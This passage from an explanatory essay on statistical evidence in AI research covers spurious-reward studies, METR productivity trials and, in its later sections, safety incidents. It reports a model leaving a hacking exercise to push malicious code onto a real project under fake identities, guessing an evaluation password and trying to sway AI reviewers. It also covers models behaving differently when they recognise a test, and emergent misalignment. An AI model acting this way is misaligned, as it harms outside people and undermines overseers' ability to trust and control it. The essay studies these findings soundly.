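The choice of questions cannot explain a gain of 21.4 points. On 500 questions the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, even without pairing, so the gain is about seven sigma. The gain also appeared when the chance of a reward was changed from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1%.

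But the effect was narrow, as Shao and colleagues pointed out from the start. Random and incorrect rewards almost never improved models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and made some worse. Even the Qwen model gained much less on new questions. Random and incorrect rewards each raised its score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, all rewards other than correct ones changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

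Shao and colleagues also retested two earlier methods that had done well on Qwen models. One trains a model on a single example and the other on the majority vote of its own answers. Both often failed to improve models from other families.

### Why a coin toss could raise a score

Random rewards are unrelated to which answers are right, so on average they should not push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues traced the push to *clipping*, a rule in the training algorithm that discourages changing a word's probability by more than a set fraction of its previous value, 20% in their settings. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, whereas a word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore restrains rare words more than common ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

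Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. The training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, and the score rose too. Without clipping, the score rose for some random seeds and fell for others.

On this account, the model learned no new mathematics from the random rewards. It only used a good habit more often.

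### A low starting score and a leaked test

Part of the gain from random rewards came from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in standard evaluations, and found that most of the papers had reported scores that were much too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points more than Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards*. With 64.3% as the starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5.

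Shao and colleagues' own experiments also support this. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text added 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

This makes the size of the gain very uncertain, but it does not prove that the training did nothing. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under better settings.

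The model had also probably seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got a similar gain on MATH-500. They then gave the model only the first 60% of each problem. It completed the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. It completed none of the problems word for word on a benchmark released in May 2025, after the model came out.

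Wu and colleagues randomly generated long arithmetic problems so that the test could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

There is strong evidence that MATH-500 is unreliable for this model, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in more ways than being new. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in a Llama model and in QwQ, and argued that contamination alone could not explain them. QwQ also comes from Alibaba, so only the Llama result shows the effect in another developer's model. They also calculated that clipping was too weak to teach the model anything directly.

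Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the training algorithm on a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. The algorithm favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, which supports part of Shao and colleagues' explanation. But in their language-model experiments, as Chen and colleagues report, random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

The cause was still in dispute in October 2026, when *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed the research on faulty rewards and noted that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

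Shao and colleagues have since changed their emphasis. In the first version of their abstract, they suggested that training must be bringing out useful reasoning that the model had learned earlier. In the February 2026 abstract, they say instead that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Their advice to test training methods on several families of models has held up well. In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, also called *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend random rewards as a routine control, much as medical researchers use a placebo.

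### How large was the follow-up wave?

Nobody seems to have kept a running count of follow-up work on these findings, as Strumia did for the 750 GeV excess. Chandak and colleagues report that the seven papers they examined drew from 50,000 to more than 500,000 views each on X, but views are a poor measure of research effort.

Gupta and Joshi found 58 studies of faulty rewards published up to September 2026. Most concern other questions, such as what happens when a program marks correct answers wrong, and only three appear in their account of the random-reward dispute. Other papers took up the effect more directly:

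- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the mechanism that switches a model from reasoning to memorised answers.
- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, examined a group of surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including the claim that one training example can replace a whole dataset.
- *TR-ICRL* (2026) put the rewards into the prompt as messages instead of using them for training. False rewards did worse than real ones but still better than none.
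- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards as a tool, to measure how far a model can improve without feedback on whether its answers are right.

At a rough guess, a few tens of papers have dealt mainly with this effect, and many more probably cite it in passing. The follow-up was still much smaller than the 500 papers on the 750 GeV excess, and a larger share of it was rechecks.

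### Did AI slow programmers down?

In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

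In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first result's interval only just excludes zero. If these are 95% intervals, the result is about two sigma, and any real slowdown was probably smaller than 19% because of the winner's curse. The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, so the second trial did not establish an effect either.

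The trial also had a serious selection problem. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

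The missing developers and tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimates. Its overall estimate was a speed-up of about 6%. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), examined whether differences between tasks and developers could help explain this modest figure. It found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers, and an overall speed-up of 20% under assumptions its author chose to favour high values.

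Chance could account for some of the change, since the two estimates for the original developers differ by a little over two sigma. But the tools had certainly changed too. Agents such as Claude Code had spread widely by the second trial, and a participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had become strikingly more capable since February 2025. This developer could believe in a slowdown a few months earlier but found it much harder to believe by the time of writing.

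Better tools most likely turned a small slowdown, or no effect, into a speed-up. The second trial cannot confirm this, and it does not refute the first result, which concerned early-2025 tools. A proper replication would need developers who were willing to go back to those tools and had not gained a year of practice with AI.

The gap between forecast and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work, and METR suggests they may have had the earlier gap in mind.

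### Numbers that lose their intervals

Some online posts reported the second trial's −18% as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not concluded this. The posts left out the interval, which ran from a large speed-up to a modest slowdown, and the warning about selection.

METR's *time horizons* are easy to misread in the same way. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of the form

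P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

For the strongest models, h lies in a range that few tasks cover. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The new tasks lowered the top of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

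In a March note on the sources of error, METR (2026) said that the choice of tasks alone often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, so a factor of two either way would give a range of 6 to 24 hours. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster who had predicted slower progress quotes the 12-hour estimate but advises against taking it literally.

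These estimates have not vanished, and adding tasks has made them more precise. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the individual estimates, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and some of the error cancels. But saying that a model "can do 12-hour tasks" omits both the uncertainty interval and the 50% failure rate.

### Puzzles with no solution

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason step by step fail abruptly once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of their puzzles was River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The models failed every version with more than five pairs.

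But the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed this out, and added that the scoring program had marked models wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across, while a four-person boat can take any number.

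The *Comment* also objected to the grading. If a single mistake fails a solution of 10,000 tokens (pieces of text), a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would succeed less than 37% of the time. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the model never corrects itself.

Apple's researchers accepted the point about River Crossing and restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that most models had failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They also reported that giving a model the exact method did not help on two other puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

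The objection therefore discounts the most dramatic failures and leaves the narrower finding that the models of early 2025 failed on some fairly small puzzles. The scores alone could not establish whether this revealed a basic limit on reasoning. More runs would not have exposed the error, since every model would have kept failing the impossible puzzles.

### The winter break hypothesis

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from its training data that people work less in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. As Willison quotes him, he gave the model the same programming task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. The p-value was below 2.28 in 10 million, which is just past five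 sigma.

The claim spread quickly. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the 5% difference but noted that the hypothesis was unproven. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, another researcher, Ian Arawjo, then tried to reproduce the result and could not. He also thought the difference was too small for users to notice.

A failed repeat is convincing only if its sample is large enough to detect the original effect. Lynch's figures imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A repeat would need roughly 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% level, and more if the winner's curse had inflated the first result.

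Lynch's p-value also applied only to the two prompts he tested. It makes chance variation a very unlikely explanation for the difference between their answers, but almost any change of wording can alter a model's answers, as the placeholder text did for Qwen. To show that winter mattered, he would have needed to test many different tasks and several months, and to include irrelevant changes to the prompt for comparison. Even if the difference for that one prompt was genuine, the explanation that the model had learned to take a winter break had no real support.

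### How these cases compare with the 750 GeV excess

| Finding | Significance at first | Likely reason it shrank |
|---|---|---|
| 750 GeV excess (ATLAS) | 3.9 sigma local, 2.1 global | chance |
| Random rewards improve mathematics | about 7 sigma | low starting score, leaked test, effect limited to some models |
| AI slows developers | about 2 sigma | better tools, perhaps partly chance |
| Reasoning models fail at River Crossing | not given | impossible puzzles |
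| GPT-4 Turbo writes less in winter | about 5 sigma | one task, too few comparisons |

The 750 GeV excess was weak and disappeared when the experiments collected more data of the same kind. Two of the AI findings were at or above five sigma. The problem was what their tests measured, as with the loose cable at OPERA, so collecting more answers to the same prompts would not have fixed it. Only the developer trial was statistically similar to the 750 GeV excess.

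Theorists who wrote about the excess had to wait for the two collaborations with access to the collider to recheck it. One of Shao and colleagues' training runs took about a day on eight graphics processors, so many university groups could repeat it, and Wu and colleagues published their recheck the following month. The physicists still reached agreement sooner, because two experiments repeated nearly the same search on much more data. The AI researchers changed the models, prompts and training settings from one study to the next and were still arguing 16 months later.

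Physicists also had the advantage that protons do not change, so they could use collisions in 2016 to test a claim about collisions in 2015. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a recheck may be about a different system by the time it is finished, as happened to METR.

These cases cannot show what share of AI findings fail, because they were chosen for being well known and for having something go wrong with them or with how people reported them. They may also make chance look like a rarer cause of failure than it is, since a lucky score on a 30-question test may be forgotten, while a flawed test behind a famous claim attracts critics. Chance could explain the Open-RS gains, for example, which disappeared in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest.

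There seems to be no large survey from 2025 or 2026 that repeated a representative sample of AI findings. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a set of small reasoning models, and Chandak and colleagues chose seven papers because they were popular. Gupta and Joshi compared published results without rerunning the experiments. In the one field they reviewed, the evidence is narrow: of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several of the central results came from a single seed or a single pairing of model and grader.

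## What does a single observed failure show about a model's safety?

An *existence claim* is a claim that a behaviour can occur, while a *rate claim* is about how often it occurs under given conditions. The gain from random rewards and the slowdown in METR's trial were rate claims, and such a figure can disappear when someone measures it again. One documented case is enough to establish an existence claim, and later runs in which the model behaves well do not refute it.

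The comparison with the 750 GeV excess fails for single observations. Physicists could have found the particle only as a surplus of photon pairs, not from a single pair, so any claim that it existed depended on a rate. An AI evaluator can read a forbidden action directly in the *transcript*, the log of what a model wrote and did. If the log is accurate, the evaluator needs no statistical test to establish that the action took place. But one transcript gives very little information about how often the model would repeat the action, in what other situations, or why.

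### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was testing models on a hacking exercise that required them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that in one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

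The institute reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, across seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. This is a claim that the behaviour can occur, and the evidence fully supports it.

For a rate, the number to use is the 10 runs and not the 19 actions, because most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by one agent. Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. If a run has a probability p of containing the behaviour, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is

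(1 − p)^n.

At a rate of 8.2%, a single run would miss it 92% of the time. An evaluator who had tried the exercise once would probably have had nothing to report. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is 36 runs. For rare behaviours this is close to 3/p.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
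|---|---|
| 21% | 13 |
| 8.2% | 36 |
| 2.9% | 104 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The figure of 36 is uncertain. It would be 66 if the true rate were at the bottom of the interval and 20 if it were at the top.

### Why the pooled rate misleads

No model in the exercise is known to have a rate of 8%. That figure is an average over models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
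|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The pooled rate depends on how many runs each model got. If the institute had given Mythos 5 only 10 runs and split the rest among the other models, the pooled rate would have been about 3%, even with each model's tendencies unchanged.

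The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If all the models were equally prone to the behaviour, the probability that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the 10 runs would be about 1 in 3,000. Applying a trials factor of seven, because any of the seven models could have stood out, raises the probability to about 1 in 400.

These calculations assume that the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow.

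Even the 21% rate for Mythos 5 combines runs with correct and faulty instructions. In some versions of the task, the institute had mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, so an agent that followed the instructions could not succeed. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but it also saw the behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The 21% therefore depends partly on how many runs had the faulty instructions.

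### Replaying the incident

UK AISI published its recheck on 23 October 2026. Its announcement, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes the recheck as a study of *alignment*, defined as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. The full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

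The investigators could not simply rerun the exercise on the open internet. In a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. Another AI model, with no internet access, simulated the replies of real computers and websites.

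The main question was whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person because it mistook them for part of the exercise. In its reasoning during the incident, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". The investigators first replaced such misleading words in the summary with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16.

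Once the investigators had made about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

These figures measure something different from the 21% from July. They come from runs that began when the model was already about to attack, so they measure how often it continued, not how often it would get that far. The investigators also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. With 25 runs, the interval is 87% to 100% for the first result and 4% to 30% for the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

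Mistaken identity therefore does not explain the attacks well. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusion depended on what would allow it to continue the task. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although the year was 2026. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas some random mistakes would have supported the opposite conclusion.

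Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. This mismatch between answer and action depended partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

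Replaying one incident many times tests only one situation, so the investigators also had an AI system write 100 different hacking exercises. They ran eight models on each exercise two to five times. Every run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
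|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The existence claim clearly held up, and in more models than the incident had involved. The rough order held up too, with Mythos 5 again the worst. Repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent, but this does not explain the difference between the models. Even if every repetition of a scenario had ended the same way, leaving only 100 separate results per model, the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would be about four sigma.

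The rates did not carry over from one test to another. Mythos 5 went from 21% in July to 60% here. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained access to real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated these incidents, and in one simulation, based on an impossible exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rates for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differed by a larger factor. They took such actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in the institute's 100 scenarios. The two tests used different situations and different definitions of harmful conduct. "Mythos 5.1 attacks outsiders in 0.3% of runs" therefore describes the model in a particular set of scenarios, much as a safety ranking describes a model together with its harness.

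Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a zero in the table, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. The main reason Opus 5.5 gave was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate might well rise above zero in an easier scenario. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before the end in 153 of its 200 runs.

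### Models that recognise a test

Some models appear to recognise that they are being tested, which can distort the measured failure rate in either direction. A model that concludes its targets are simulated may attack them when it would not attack real people, making the rate too high. A model that concludes its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, making the rate too low.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first problem. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in simulated tests before its release, the model carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tools' replies were fabricated, so the investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay. The attacks were still outside the model's instructions,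 even though they were simulated.

The second problem is that the newer Anthropic models may have attacked less because they noticed the test, rather than because Anthropic had trained them better. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. In the September assessment, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That is evidence that training can help, but not that it accounts for a fall from 60% to 0.3%.

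The institute recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. This seems right, because such a description does not reliably show that the behaviour would stay inside a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

### What Anthropic changed its mind about

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's analysis of the July runs, gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the other eight runs the model repeatedly tried to guess a password for the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to influence AI systems that might review its code. The nine runs therefore vary a good deal in seriousness, and the 21% figure overstates the rate of failures as bad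 as the one that made the news.

Anthropic's own four incidents show how hard it is to say why a model did something. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of them as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements.

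In one of the experiments behind the change, Anthropic took the replies that Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed each one, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the replies came from a real system. The replies had contained enough information to show this, but something about being in the middle of the task had changed how the model interpreted them.

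A single run can also be falsely reassuring. In another of the four incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped. Someone reading only that transcript would conclude that the model stops once it knows the accounts are real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, and the company now thinks that the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

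Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four. Four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because the search was deliberately wide and its first stage found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts. A model without internet access cannot attack a real target, whatever its tendencies, so a useful rate would count only the runs in which the model could have reached one.

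### A finding that held up

Emergent misalignment is a surprising safety result that held up when other researchers followed it up. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The training data contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans.

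Betley and colleagues selected eight questions, and their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to them about 20% of the time, compared with practically never for the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. One would expect this drop from the winner's curse, since the eight questions were chosen partly because they brought out the effect. But 6% is far above the original model's level, and the result did not depend on one unlucky training run, because they had trained several copies with different seeds.

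A control model trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Apparently, the assistant in the examples also had to be harming a user who had not asked for such code.

Later work showed that emergent misalignment occurs in more settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models from three families, including one with half a billion parameters, and in up to 40% of answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also found it after reinforcement learning, and showed that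 training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed it.

The same research made it harder to state a single rate. Betley and colleagues had already found almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of their main model. The share of misaligned answers ranges from about zero to 40%, depending on the model, the training data and the questions. The finding that training on a narrow bad example can make a model broadly misaligned has held up well, but the figure of 20% misaligned answers applied only to one model and eight questions.

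### Anecdotes, controls and chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a general complaint about evidence of this kind in research on *scheming*, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which had to interpret an incident of its own a year later.

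Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she might equally have been naming two things she saw. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming research similarly relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, attributed human traits to models too readily and had no clear theory of what scheming was.

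Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped start this line of research, replied online that he was glad to see the criticism and agreed that future work should be more rigorous, but he did not accept that the work had been a mistake. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), which he wrote with three colleagues, explains the reason for the work most clearly. It proposes deliberately creating models with a particular failure, much as biologists breed mice with a particular disease, to learn how the failure arises and whether a treatment works.

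Both arguments are good, but they apply to different claims. One sound transcript refutes the claim that models never deceive people unless told to, even if it is only an anecdote. Similarly, researchers can test a treatment for a disease without knowing how common the disease is. Anthropic's summer 2026 collection of failures by AI agents is evidence of this type. It describes what researchers found when they deliberately looked for substantial misalignment under controlled conditions, not what an ordinary user would encounter.

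The criticism is much stronger against claims about frequency and motive. A hundred transcripts found by searching for failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate if nobody recorded how many attempts it took to find them. A transcript in which a model writes that it intends to deceive someone is weak evidence of a stable goal. Anthropic's retraction illustrates the same problem with relying on what a model says about itself, though in that case the company had believed a model's innocent account.

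Controls separate these explanations. One control was the insecure code written for a security class, and another was the fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same replies without the task. The institute's 16 additions to the summary served a similar purpose, since they changed only what the model had been told. "Motivated reasoning" remains a human term for a pattern in text, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that their evidence for its cause in training is indirect. But the evidence for the pattern now comes from more than one transcript, and someone who doubts the explanation can test another one against the same experiments.

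## What does a non-significant safety result show?

Many safety tests turn up nothing alarming. For example, beginners might do no better in a laboratory with AI than without it, or a model might never sabotage the research it is given. A null result like this may mean that there is no hazard, or that the test was too small or too artificial to reveal one.

Significance testing is poorly suited to telling these apart. A 5% threshold limits how often researchers report an effect that doesn't exist, but not how often they miss a real one. That was a reasonable priority for the 750 GeV excess. Theorists spent some months on the false alarm, and if physicists had missed a real particle, they could still have found it in later data. Missing a hazard in an AI system may do far more harm, because a developer may rely on the result when deciding to release the system.

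### Nine people out of 153

By early 2025, AI systems did better than most specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the researchers behind a trial on this subject (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

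Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their misuse filters were switched off. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

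The researchers chose the main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The whole comparison therefore rests on nine people. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

### What the trial could have detected

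The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if there is a real effect of a stated size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but they expected many more people to succeed than did. The subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in a separate survey also expected many more to succeed.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
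|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the plan | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had much less power than planned, and Hong and colleagues describe it as underpowered. They calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting an *odds ratio* of 2, meaning that AI doubles the odds of success. That would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, was 73%.

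The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 320, roughly four times the size of the actual groups. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces n to about 250.

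The formula also gives the smallest effect that a trial of a given size can reliably detect. With about 76 people in each group and a one-sided test, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 20%, three times the rate without it, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Power determines how much a null result should change someone's mind. If a test has 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a null result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by

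(1 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.67.

Someone who initially thought that doubled odds of success and no effect were equally likely should still give the doubling a 40% chance after a non-significant result. If the test had 80% power, the multiplier would be 0.21 and the chance would fall to 17%.

The actual counts are more informative than the label "non-significant", which can describe both a result just short of the threshold and one that points the other way. Given nine successes in total, getting four with AI and five without is about 2.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability of a doubling would fall to about 29%. This is moderate evidence against a doubling, but far too weak to rule one out.

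### Reading the interval

A confidence interval shows which effects the data do not rule out. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. This rules out the 21.6-point gain the trial was designed to detect, but not a doubling, which would be a gain of 6.6 points. The trial is therefore informative, but it does not prove that AI is useless to beginners.

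Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that an effect is small. They choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then test whether the data exclude effects of that size or larger. Because they must show that the effect is small rather than assume it, a small sample makes a reassuring conclusion harder to reach instead of easier. The usual version requires a 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin on both sides, though only the upper side matters for a hazard.

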